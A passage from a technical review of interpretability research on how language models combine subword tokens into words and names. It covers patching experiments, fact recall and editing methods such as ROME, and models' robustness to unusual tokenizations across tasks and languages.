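where kᵢ determines which inputs activate neuron i and vᵢ is the vector that the neuron then adds. A strict lookup would need one neuron per word. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft", meaning that the model combines several vectors to form a word and may store the word in more than one layer. The overlapping neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for "social security" would work in this way. In such a system, there is no clear line between retrieving a word and composing it.

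The artificial splits show that the model doesn't rely only on a lookup table of token sequences from its training text. Llama 2's tokenizer always keeps "poor" whole, so the model can hardly ever have seen the word split into `_po`, `or` in training, yet it recovers the word almost perfectly. Whatever the model stores must therefore be reachable by more than one sequence of tokens. The model also doesn't simply join the pieces, since "develfopment" leads to a state close to "development". It seems to recognise words it knows from incomplete or unfamiliar token sequences.

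The balance may depend on the model and the word. Peng and colleagues suggest that the Llama 3 models, which have to process a word's pieces together, may rely more on memorisation than Gemma 2 or Aya Expanse. In all six models they tested, sums of separately processed pieces matched the whole word better for words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared" and "hotpot", than for root words, such as "dog" and "progress". The patterns were similar before and after instruction tuning, so they must arise in pre-training.

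A literal lookup table can take over part of the work of combining tokens. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, trained a model with a built-in table called Engram. At each position, the last two and the last three tokens select stored vectors, and a gate computed from the hidden state determines how much of them to add to the residual stream. They compared this model with one that had no table but the same number of parameters and the same computation per token. At the last tokens of names, the states in layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those in about layer 12 of the other model. The gate opened at the ends of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "the Milky Way".

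Cheng and colleagues also placed a single table at each depth of a smaller, 12-layer model. It worked best in the second layer, the same depth as Busigin and Pinter's layer 1. Cheng and colleagues explain that this is early enough to save the model from assembling words itself, and that one round of attention has already given the gate some context. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that the method is now used outside the laboratory, in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has Engram tables in its second and fifteenth layers.

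These results show that a lookup can replace some of what ordinary early layers do, so those layers plausibly do something equivalent to a lookup. Ordinary models may still work differently, since two different methods can give the same result.

### Layer 1 or layer 15?

Kaplan and colleagues' lens works best around layer 15 of Llama 2, and MLP updates carrying the word begin to appear around layers 3 and 4, yet patching points to layer 1 of the same model. Much of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Patching tests only whether a vector is sufficient to change the outcome after all the remaining layers have processed it. A contribution with a similarity of 0.053 to the word's embedding can be enough to change the outcome but far too weak for the lens to detect.

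Patching can succeed before the model has assembled the word. Busigin and Pinter found that when the first token differs, replacing the whole hidden state at the last token after layer 2 closes at least 80% of the gap. But a state that contained `_po` and `or` side by side, without combining them, would close the gap just as well if later layers could combine them. The depth at which patching closes 80% of the gap therefore shows when enough information about the first token has reached the last token, and assembly may finish later.

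The removal experiments are harder to reconcile. Busigin and Pinter found that no single MLP after layer 3 matters much, while Kaplan and colleagues did great damage by removing one or two updates, most of which presumably came from later layers. The results differ perhaps because Kaplan and colleagues chose which updates to remove separately for each word. If the decisive update comes in layer 6 for one word and layer 11 for another, removing layer 6 for every word will hardly change the average. The outcome measures also differ. With the lens, the right word must rank first among 32,000 tokens, while canonicity compares states near the output, where later layers may have compensated for the loss. Applying both measures to the same words and removals would show which explanation is right.

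### Longer words

Busigin and Pinter extended the paired design to words they had split into as many as six tokens, with pairs that differed only in the first token. They replaced the whole state at the last token, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer at which this closed 80% of the gap. For two-token words, this was layer 2. A third token added about three layers, but each further token added less than one, so the result for six-token words was layer 6.

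The differing token's distance from the end of the word matters, as well as the word's length. In three-token words that differed only in the middle token, the patch closed 80% of the gap by layer 3 rather than layer 5. This suggests that some of the information from the first token travels through the tokens in between. To test this, Busigin and Pinter reversed the patch, replacing the state at a middle token in a successful run with the state from the failed run. Both words have the same middle tokens, so the two states differ only in what they have received from the first token.

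Replacing the state at a middle token lowered canonicity at the last token, which means that the middle positions act as relays. Each position mattered for only two or three layers, about one layer later than the position before it. In five-token words, replacing all the middle states at once lowered canonicity by up to 21%, 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing each one separately. The relays must therefore be partly redundant, so that the others can compensate when only one is replaced.

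The largest drop still leaves most of the canonicity intact, and at least some of the information probably goes straight from the first token to the last. In the "Layla" example, Mehta and colleagues could read "Lay" at the middle token. Busigin and Pinter's results on relays make it more likely that such intermediate states contribute to the whole word. However, they show only that a relay passes on information about the first token, which may not take the form of an assembled fragment.

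### Twelve models and the role of position encoding

Both stages appear in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested, which range from 410 million to 7.1 billion parameters. In every model, the MLPs' contribution peaks while attention is collecting information from the first token or just afterwards. But the depth at which this happens varies greatly. For two-token words, the table gives the share of the gap closed by replacing the last token's state after layer 1. It also gives the first layer at which replacing that state closes 80% of the gap, for words of two, three and four tokens.

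| Model | Position encoding | Layers | Gap closed after layer 1 | 80% depth (2 / 3 / 4 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | Rotary | 28 | 82.8% | 1 / 2 / 5 |
| Pythia 410M | Rotary | 24 | 74.0% | 3 / 5 / 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Rotary | 32 | 62.2% | 3 / 5 / 6 |
| Llama 2 7B | Rotary | 32 | 60.5% | 2 / 5 / 5 |
| Pythia 1B | Rotary | 16 | 59.9% | 3 / 5 / 6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Rotary | 26 | 51.9% | 2 / 4 / 5 |
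| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 51.0% | 5 / 10 / 17 |
| OPT 1.3B | Learned | 24 | 25.8% | 7 / 10 / 11 |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned | 32 | 15.7% | 10 / 13 / 14 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned | 24 | 4.0% | 5 / 8 / 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | Learned | 36 | 2.3% | 7 / 13 / 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 2.3% | 7 / 14 / 17 |

Busigin and Pinter summarise the split as 1 to 5 layers for models with rotary encoding and 5 to 10 for models that learn a vector for each absolute position. For words of any given length, the two groups don't overlap. BLOOM uses ALiBi, a penalty on attention that grows with distance. It falls between the two groups on short words and within the learned-position group on long ones. Size, depth, training data and type of MLP don't separate the groups.

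All five models with learned positions use GPT-2's tokenizer, and GPT-J is the only rotary model that does. Without GPT-J, the tokenizer would explain the difference between the two groups just as well as position encoding does. The percentages are also less comparable across models than they appear, because Busigin and Pinter had to adjust how far apart in canonicity a successful and a failed split must be in each model. The minimum difference is 0.30 in Llama 2 but only 0.05 in GPT-Neo, so GPT-Neo's percentages can refer to a much smaller gap.

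Their explanation is that a rotary model can attend precisely to the previous token in a single step, whereas a model with learned positions must first compute which tokens are neighbours from their absolute positions, which takes several layers. They say they have not tested this explanation.

Separate research supports what they say about rotary models. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) shows how such a model can build a head that attends to the previous token. Rotary encoding takes the two vectors that attention compares, divides each into pairs of numbers, and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token. A head can learn vectors for which this pair's score for a token d places back is proportional to cos(d − 1), which is highest for the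 previous token. Because a full turn is 2π radians, no other whole number of tokens gives exactly this maximum score, and lengthening the vectors can make the preference as sharp as one likes. Barbero and colleagues found a head with this pattern in the first layer of Gemma 7B. They also proved that, for random vectors, the expected score is zero at every distance. Rotary encoding therefore doesn't favour nearby tokens automatically, and the model still has to learn the previous-token pattern, although the encoding makes it easy to learn.

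The other half of the explanation looks weaker, because the smallest GPT-2 also has learned positions, yet the first-layer attention preferences that Kamoda and colleagues found in it are already suited to joining neighbouring tokens. Learned positions therefore don't prevent useful attention in the first layer. These preferences are less exact than a rotary head's can be, which might matter. But if GPT-2 Large and XL resemble the smallest version, they have suitable attention several layers before patching has much effect, and something other than finding the neighbouring token must cause the delay. Training otherwise identical models with different position encodings would show whether the encoding contributes to the delay at all.

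### Predicting which splits will fail

If early layers largely determine whether a split word succeeds, one should be able to predict the outcome from an early hidden state. Busigin and Pinter took the splits in the top and bottom fifths by canonicity and averaged the states in each group after layer 2 of Llama 2. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and the score of a new split is the projection of its state onto that direction:

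score = state · (mean of successes − mean of failures) ÷ length of that difference

This separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words. For split words placed in Wikipedia sentences, with canonicity recomputed there, a probe trained on those states reached 0.97. A probe trained only on isolated words still reached 0.91 on new words in sentences. Across all twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 in sentences.

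These figures are higher than they would be across all splits because Busigin and Pinter left out the middle 60%, where success and failure are hardest to tell apart. The probe may also rely partly on which token comes last, rather than on assembly. In the examples above, the failed split always had the shorter last token, and the state after layer 2 still contains much of the last token's embedding. They kept all splits of a word together in either the training or the test data, but different words with the same last token could appear in both. The probe's accuracy does rise over the first few layers, so it must use more than the embedding. Comparing it with a second probe given only the last token would show how much more.

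Busigin and Pinter suggest that such a probe could flag failures before the model finishes its answer. This would be most useful for surnames and technical terms, which the tokenizer always splits. But these words have no single-token form, so they have no canonicity, and there is no direct way to train the probe on them or check its predictions.

Neither the patching experiments nor Kaplan and colleagues' removal experiments show whether the same heads and MLPs build representations of words that have no token of their own. Llama 2 has a token for "poor" and learned a representation of the word from it, so when the model recovers the word from `_po` and `or`, it may only be retrieving that representation. Llama 2 has no token for "northeastern" to learn from in this way. Kaplan and colleagues could still read most words of this kind out of the hidden states, so the model does represent many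 of them.

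## Names and stored facts: a case study

"Michael" and "Jordan" are both common enough to be single tokens. A model still has to combine them before it can recall which sport Michael Jordan played, because many other people share each name. Research on how models recall facts is therefore also research on how they combine tokens, often in cases where the tokenizer has not split any word.

### Facts gather at the end of a name

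Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for the hidden states that matter when GPT-2 XL completes sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They ran the model normally on 1,000 statements and saved its states. Then they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer ("Seattle") by 18.6 percentage points on average. They repeated the noisy run while restoring one saved state at a time, and measured how much of the lost probability each state recovered.

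Restoring late states just before the answer helped, as expected, but so did restoring middle-layer states at the subject's last token. A single state there, in layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

This location is unsurprising in a decoder, where no earlier position has received the whole name. However, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same early site, again mainly in the MLPs, in four masked diffusion models. These models fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right, and their attention normally runs in both directions, so they could in principle assemble a name at any of its tokens. One-way attention may therefore not be the only reason models use the last token. The pattern could also be inherited, since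 developers have built some diffusion models from ordinary decoders.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) examined what the state at that position contains. For each subject, they collected Wikipedia paragraphs about it and kept the tokens that were neither common words nor word fragments. They then applied the logit lens to the state at the subject's last token and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. The attributes rate is the share of these 50 that appear among the tokens kept from Wikipedia.

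The rate rose with depth to nearly 50% in both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The average of the subject's token embeddings scored only 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of the related terms must come from the layers above. For "Joe Montana", GPT-J's list included "NFL" and "quarterback". But the measure is loose. GPT-2's list for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Thailand" and "Bangkok", which could easily appear in an article about him without being facts about him.

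When Geva and colleagues removed the MLP outputs of ten consecutive early layers at the last subject token, the rate in GPT-2's layer 40 fell by about 88%. Removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. This smaller drop does not show that the model can do without the earlier tokens of a name, because attention outside the ten removed layers can still bring in information from them, and the last token alone may suggest many related words.

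Attention heads in later layers, at the end of the prompt, extract the answer from the information gathered at the subject's last token. When the researchers gave those heads subject states from early layers instead, extraction happened up to 50% less often. Before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the lens's list for the subject. The state therefore contains a broad description of the subject, and the heads select the part that answers the question.

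### Adding Michael to Jordan

The Google DeepMind series that included the truncation test aimed to explain in more detail how the early MLPs look up a fact. The team chose 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football and asked Pythia 2.8B for each one's sport, with one example about golf at the start of each prompt. They kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%, which should limit lucky guesses but may not exclude them all.

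They worked backwards from the answer. One attention head, in layer 16, attends from the end of the prompt to the last token of the athlete's name and contributes directly to the answer. Its matrices V and O, together with the model's output row u for each sport, give a linear readout of any state at that token:

score(sport) = u(sport) · O · V · state

This readout comes from the model's own weights, so it needed no training and could not overfit the list of athletes. The team then simplified the earlier layers step by step.

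| Version of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model, on athletes selected because it got them right | 100% |
| Later layers replaced by the linear readout | 98% |
| Readout applied after layer 6 | about 90% |
| Name without the rest of the prompt, and no attention from layer 2 onwards | up to 94% |
| The same, stopping after layer 6 | 85% |
| Two-token names, with a fixed sum of the two names as input to MLPs 2 to 6 | 86% |

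Layers are numbered from zero, and removing attention here means replacing its output with an average. The name works almost as well without the rest of the prompt, so the model apparently looks up the sport whenever the name appears, whether or not a question about sport follows. Information from the first name has largely reached the surname by the end of layer 1. MLPs 2 to 6 then look up the sport, with attention contributing little.

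For names of two tokens, the input to these MLPs is close to a plain sum:

state(Michael Jordan) ≈ first(Michael) + last(Jordan) + constant

Here last(Jordan) is the token's embedding plus the output of MLP 0, which in Pythia depends only on the current token. The vector first(Michael) is what the attention heads in layers 0 and 1 copy from the previous position when their attention weights are fixed at their average values. The two functions differ, so the model can distinguish Duncan the first name from Duncan the surname.

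A tokenizer that cut text only at spaces would also produce the two tokens "Michael" and "Jordan", so the model would still have to do all the work of joining them. This is strong evidence against the simple form of claim (c), that assembly is necessary because of the tokenizer's boundaries. Splitting words might still add to the work, and the study does not show that the components that join "Michael" to "Jordan" also join the pieces of "northeastern".

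### Why the sum is not enough

The sum contains both names, but it is a misleading basis for recalling a fact. Any linear score s computed from it satisfies

s(Michael Jordan) + s(Tim Duncan) = s(Michael Duncan) + s(Tim Jordan)

because both sides add up the same four name vectors. If a linear readout gives both real basketball players a score above some threshold, at least one of the swapped names must also score above it. A probe trained on the sums did reach about 50% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing, probably because some athletes have distinctive names. To do much better, the model needs a nonlinear step that responds to the combination.

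Google DeepMind tested two accounts of this step. In single-step detokenization, individual neurons detect combinations of tokens. A neuron could detect "Michael Jordan" by computing max(0, M + J − 1), where M is 1 if "Michael" is present, J is 1 if "Jordan" is present, and each is 0 otherwise. Each neuron would detect several athletes' names, and the overlaps would average out, as with the neurons for "social security". In "hash and lookup", early MLPs turn each name into a vector nearly at right angles to every other name's vector, even when the names share a token. Later MLPs can recognise each vector and add the sport without confusing Michael Jordan with Michael Duncan.

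| Account | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single step | MLPs 2 to 6 work independently | Cutting the connections between them did clear damage, especially those from MLP 2 |
| Single step | The same neurons supply every fact about a person | For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the neurons' effects hardly correlated |
| Single step | Neurons that feed the readout combine the names themselves | They accounted for a median of 23% of the combination effect |
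| Hash and lookup | The sport is unreadable until the lookup starts | Probe accuracy rose fairly smoothly, though it jumped between layers 4 and 5 |
| Hash and lookup | Early layers treat real and unknown names alike | MLP outputs were larger for real names, even in MLP 1 |
| Hash and lookup | Early MLPs break up the sum | They did, by more than chance would explain |

The 23% figure comes from a measure of how much a quantity responds to a combination beyond its response to the parts:

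excess = mean(Michael Jordan) − mean(other first names + Jordan) − mean(Michael + other surnames) + mean(neither name)

This excess is zero if the effects of the two names simply add up. The team measured how much of it each neuron's own nonlinear function created. Most of the excess that reached the readout came from earlier layers, so the lookup takes more than one step. The team warns against relying too heavily on this experiment, which required many subjective choices.

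The last test in the table compared the average MLP output for two real names with the average for the same names after swapping surnames. The distance between the averages would be 0 for a linear function, and 1 if the swapped names were no closer than arbitrary unknown ones. Most MLPs scored 0.6 to 0.7. The same MLPs with shuffled weights scored 0.2 to 0.4, which suggests training made them better at breaking up the sum.

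The results rule out the single-step account and the strict version of hash and lookup. A looser version, in which early layers mostly hash but already add some information about the sport, fits the evidence, but the team admits that it is very hard to falsify. They found one neuron in layer 5 that distinguishes baseball players from the other athletes with an AUROC of 0.89. Replacing its activation with an average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. On Wikipedia text, however, the neuron also fires on "External" in "External Links". The team concluded that they had mostly failed to explain the lookup at the level of neurons. Their findings about where the model combines the two names and how many layers the lookup takes don't depend on that explanation.

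### Known names, unknown names and single neurons

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a similar circuit in Gemma 2 for films, songs and cities as well as basketball players. Using sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, they also found that the state at the end of a name indicates whether the model can recall anything about it. One direction is active for the real titles "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", and another for the invented titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The invented titles end in the same words as the real ones, so the difference must come from the earlier words.

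Adding the direction for unknown names to the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B's chat version made the model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, many of which it would otherwise have tried to answer. Adding the direction for known names led it to invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. The directions also change how strongly the later heads that extract facts attend to the name. The added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, but random directions added at the same strength provide a control. The directions may track how familiar a sequence of tokens is more than whether the model has stored facts about it, since the two usually occur together.

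A more recent result seems to contradict DeepMind's failure to find an explanation in single neurons. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for one neuron per entity, which they call an entity cell. They standardised each neuron's activation at the last token of a name against generic prompts, then ranked neurons by

stability = (mean activation)² ÷ standard deviation

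over different prompts about the same entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron lay in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of 200 popular entities. Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 reduced a score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump barely changed. In all, 131 of the 200 neurons passed a test of this kind.

Yona and colleagues also replaced the name in a question with "X", gave that position an average entity vector, and activated a single neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which probably inflates the result. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other six models.

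Some of these neurons may respond to a name's last word rather than to the assembled name. In the published list, "Japan" shares a neuron with "Empire of Japan", "Madrid" with "Atlético de Madrid", and "Troy" with "Helen of Troy". "Mexico" and "New Mexico" have different neurons, so this cannot be true of every entity. But the method compares prompts about an entity only with generic prompts, not with names that share a last word. Many of the 200 entities are countries and cities with one-word names, which may need no assembly. The athletes were a harder test, because the model had to tell apart many people with common names. Ranking the neurons against prompts about other people called Jordan or Duncan would show how far the two results conflict.

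### The same entity under different names

A name alone may also not be enough to identify an entity, however it is tokenized. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) measured how cleanly the states for mentions of one entity separate from those for other entities, on a scale from 0 to 1. For ambiguous names, Llama 2 7B's score rose from 0.38 at layer 0 to 0.87 at layer 8. By layer 8, the model had separated mentions of Georgia the country from mentions of Georgia the US state. When the same entity appeared under different names, the score rose from 0.30 to 0.81.

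Sakata and colleagues gave the model each sentence twice and used its state at the second mention of the name, which could therefore include information from words that follow the name. They also compressed the states with a method that uses the entity labels, which may raise the scores, though they did this at every layer. The increase in scores across layers suggests that early layers combine a name with its context as well as joining its tokens. They would still need to combine the name with its context if the tokenizer gave every name a single token.

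Morand and colleagues found no layer where the representation of a name is complete. Removing any one attention or MLP block after the first layer hardly changed the state at the name's last token. The average of the states at all the name's tokens was better than the last-token state for reproducing the name, but worse for finding facts. A linear map trained on 50 landmarks identified the right country from the last-token state for 74% of new landmarks. This fits the earlier evidence that the last token comes to represent the entity at the expense of its spelling.

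Evidence that models recognise names before their last token is weaker. Morand and colleagues' readout produces "Mandelbrot" from the state at `el`, which comes before `bro` and `t`. But in this version, the readout could also draw on the full sentence. It produces "Mandelbrot" even from the "and" before the name, where it must be copying from the text, so it may also be copying at `el`.

### Editing what a model has stored

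Meng and colleagues used the state at the last subject token to change facts, with a method called ROME. It treats the second matrix W of an MLP as a memory. The neurons' activations at that token form a key k, and the MLP's output is Wk. ROME first finds an output v that would make the model give the new answer, such as "Paris" for the location of the Space Needle. It then changes the matrix to

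W′ = W + (v − Wk) · dᵀ ÷ (d · k), where d = C⁻¹k

and C records which keys are common in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For any other key j, the output changes by (v − Wk) multiplied by (d · j) ÷ (d · k), which is small if the keys have little in common. On a test with 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. This doesn't prove that the model had stored the old fact in that matrix. Geva and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that edits can also work in places where tracing does not locate the fact.

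The method needs keys specific to an entity, which assembly provides. *BetaEdit* (2026) reports that when edits to Llama 3 took their keys from the last token of the prompt, often a word like "is", success fell to 54.7% after 300 successive edits, and the model was effectively unusable by 2,000. With keys from the subject's last token, the model could withstand 10,000 edits.

The same property causes trouble when several edits concern one subject. The key is computed at the end of the name, before the model has processed the words that specify the fact, so every fact about the Space Needle has nearly the same key. If two edits require different outputs v₁ and v₂ for the same key, no matrix can produce both, and the least-squares solution produces their average. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) measured the effect in MEMIT, a successor to ROME that makes many edits at once. When all the edits shared one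 subject, success dropped sharply for batches of two and fell below 50% for batches of ten. When the subjects differed, batch size made almost no difference. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) found similar interference between edits made one after another.

An edit may also fail to carry over to another name for the same entity. In one test in *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026), an edit changes who the musician Prince's sibling is, and the model must then give the new answer for "Prince Roger Nelson". The two names end in different words, so the edit can carry over only if the model has brought their representations close together before the edited layer. Sakata and colleagues' results suggest that Llama 2 often does this within the first quarter of its layers. It did much worse with very different names, such as "Saski Baskonia" and "Taugrés" for the same basketball team, where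 it scored 0.5.

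## Giving trained models unfamiliar splits

The patching experiments split single words artificially and compared hidden states. Researchers can also re-split an entire prompt and compare the model's answers. The text stays the same and only the token sequence changes, so any difference in the answers must come from the new splits. If a model still answers well with splits that almost never appeared in training, it can either assemble words from unfamiliar pieces or manage without assembling them.

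### Random pieces and single characters

In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 20 benchmarks with three instruction-tuned models, which had been trained further on examples of requests and good responses. In one condition, they made every character of the prompt a separate token. In the other, they replaced each canonical token with a sequence of valid tokens that spells it, chosen uniformly at random from all such sequences.

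To do this, they count the ways of splitting the rest of a token from each position i onwards. This count, W(i), is 1 at the end of the token. Elsewhere it is

W(i) = Σ W(j), summed over every j > i for which the characters from i to j form a valid token

At position i, the algorithm makes its next cut at j with probability W(j) ÷ W(i). Suppose `cat`, `ca`, `at` and the three single letters are all valid tokens. Then "cat" can be spelled in four ways, two of which begin with `c`. The algorithm starts with `c` half the time and chooses each of the four spellings a quarter of the time. Picking evenly among the three possible first pieces would instead leave `cat` whole a third of the time. The correct method can also leave a token whole, but it rarely does so for long tokens because they have so many splits.

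The table gives each model's score on the re-split prompts as a percentage of its normal score, averaged over the benchmarks.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Finer splits generally lowered performance more. Qwen also performed well in Chinese, where splitting text into single characters lowered its score from 77.8 to 74.2 on a general knowledge test and from 78.8 to 76.8 on mathematics.

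These percentages overstate how much ability survives, because eleven of the benchmarks are multiple choice and a model that guesses still gets some answers right. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with four options each, OLMo fell from 85.4% to 36.4% with single characters, which counts as keeping 43% of its score. Guessing gives 25%, so OLMo kept only 19% of its lead over guessing. On the Winograd questions, which have two options, Qwen fell from 72.4% to 45.8%, which counts as keeping 63% of its score but is no better than guessing. Qwen was robust on other benchmarks, however. On ARC-Easy it lost only 3.6 points with single characters, from a score of 94.4%.

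The models kept more of their score on questions that require a written answer than on multiple-choice questions. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because the models write in canonical tokens however the prompt is split, so a growing share of the text they draw on has a familiar form. Correcting for guessing would widen the difference, since guessing raises only the multiple-choice scores.

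### Recognising a word and replying sensibly

Base models, which have only been pre-trained and continue a text, did far worse. When Zheng and colleagues gave them requests split into single characters, they produced text such as "I aam glade tio hear". At best, about 32% of the words they wrote were on a list of 10,000 common English words. Most of the improvement over base models came with the first stage of instruction tuning.

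Two further tests suggest that the base models' trouble is not in recognising the words. The researchers split 500 common words into single characters and asked the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B to repeat each word, correcting any typos. The base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the tuned model 92.0%. The researchers then showed each model a misspelled word in canonical tokens next to the correct word in single characters, and asked which was misspelled. The base model was right 48.2% of the time and the tuned model 55.8%; guessing would give 50%.

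Zheng and colleagues conclude that both models recognise the word but treat the unusual split as a spelling mistake. The base model then continues in the same faulty style, while the tuned model has learned to reply fluently to any request. The tuned model may have a slight ability to tell unusual splits from misspellings, because its score of 55.8% on 500 words is about 2.6 standard errors above chance. Repeating a word is imperfect evidence of recognition, since a model could copy the letters of a word it hasn't learned, and invented words would have been a good control for this.

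An experiment that varied the training data supports the part of the explanation about style. After ordinary instruction tuning, 79% of the words that a small Llama model wrote in reply to requests split into single characters were on the list. This fell to 7% when the researchers removed the markers that separate request from response in the training data, and to 18% when they kept the markers but replaced the request with the opening of the response. So the model seems to need training examples in which the request and the response are different kinds of text, with a clear boundary between them.

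If this is right, models learn to assemble words from unfamiliar pieces in pre-training, and instruction tuning changes what they do after assembling them. Peng and colleagues found similar patterns of composition before and after instruction tuning, which gives this view some support.

### Tasks where another split works better

Zheng and colleagues also looked for tasks on which the canonical split holds a model back. They found four for Llama 3.1 8B.

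| Task | Alternative split | Canonical | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a letter in a word | Single characters | 66.5% | 73.5% |
| Write words whose initials spell a given string | Single characters | 49.7% | 57.4% |
| Choose the right description of a piece of code | Single characters | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Add or subtract ten-digit numbers | Groups of three digits from the right | 36.5% | 70.2% |

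The first two gains are unsurprising, because single characters supply letters that the model would otherwise have to recall. The 14-point gain on code is harder to explain this way, since working out what a program does seems to require little spelling. Single characters also give the model several times as many positions to compute over, which might help regardless of what the tokens contain. Adding filler tokens to a canonical prompt to match the length of the single-character version would test this.

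The arithmetic result has a longer history. GPT-3's tokenizer had tokens for only some three-digit numbers, depending on how often they occurred in its data. Its successor, used for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had a token for every number of up to three digits and split longer numbers into groups of three from the left. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) showed why splitting from the left was a poor choice for addition.

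| | Cut from the left | Cut from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | `830` `208` `0` | `8` `302` `080` |
| Second number | `352` `945` `6` | `3` `529` `456` |
| Sum | `118` `315` `36` | `11` `831` `536` |

With cuts from the right, each token of the sum covers the same decimal places as one token of each number being added. Cutting from the left breaks this alignment whenever the sum is longer than the numbers added. Here, the fourth digit of the sum, a 3, begins the sum's second token, but it comes from adding the 0 and the 2 that end the two numbers' first tokens, plus a carry.

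OpenAI's interface accepted only text, so Singh and Strouse forced the tokenizer to cut numbers from the right by adding commas to them. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Commas change the text as well as the tokens, but the familiar format probably wasn't what helped, because spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs in the same places worked about as well. Separators that marked the cuts from the left did not help, nor did extra spaces around the plus and equals signs, so the benefit didn't come from having more tokens to compute over.

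The mistakes fit this explanation closely. When the sum had more digits than either number being added, GPT-3.5 was right only 8.25% of the time with digits grouped from the left. Nearly all its wrong answers had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. When the sum had as many digits as one of the numbers, the direction of grouping made little difference.

Singh and Strouse found a smaller gap in GPT-4, and they nearly closed it in GPT-3.5 by having the model rewrite the problem with commas before solving it. The later result on Llama 3.1 rules out the format as the cause in that model, because Zheng and colleagues changed the tokens without changing the text. But regrouping digits does not solve every problem with arithmetic. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) reports that models of various sizes, with various tokenizers, all struggled to add several numbers at once because they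 rely on a heuristic with only one digit of lookahead.

Models may not fully assemble numbers from their tokens. If early layers combined `830`, `208` and `0` into a single representation of the number's value, where the number was split should hardly matter to later layers. The errors on the fourth digit suggest that GPT-3.5 was still computing with the separate tokens when it wrote the sum.

### Other languages

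English is probably the easiest case, since it makes up so much of the training data. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) repeated the test in 27 languages, with six tasks and three instruction-tuned models. The table gives the average loss as a percentage of the canonical score.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
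|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |

Larger models were somewhat more robust. On questions about a given passage, random splits lowered the score of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 by 14.6% and that of the 14-billion-parameter version by 10.8%.

The languages most affected varied with the model and the task. On translated ARC questions, English was among the most stable languages. As the splits became finer, Qwen's accuracy fell furthest in languages such as Basque, Dutch and Hungarian, and Gemma's in Dutch, Swedish, Croatian and Basque. Llama's accuracy fell a lot even in German, French and Portuguese.

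The pattern was different when Ghosh and Jyothi used the final state at the last token of a sentence to find the sentence's translation. Thai was the most sensitive language in all three models, while Chinese, Japanese and Korean usually changed less. European languages with plenty of training data had the highest accuracy with canonical tokens but also the largest losses, so having plenty of data doesn't protect a language in every task.

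Ghosh and Jyothi attribute the differences to fragmentation, the average number of tokens per word in the canonical split. Their evidence for this is thin. They used a regression to predict whether a model answers an ARC question correctly after re-splitting, from whether it did so before and how fragmented the question was. More fragmented questions did worse, but they report coefficients for only four languages:

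| Language | Effect of fragmentation |
|---|---|
| English | −1.11 |
| Chinese | −0.97 |
| Italian | −0.15 |
| Basque | −0.14 |

The effect is weakest in Basque, one of the languages that lost the most. The regression also compares questions within a language, so it cannot show that fragmentation explains the differences between languages. Ghosh and Jyothi acknowledge that they did not separate fragmentation from other factors, such as the amount of training data in each language.

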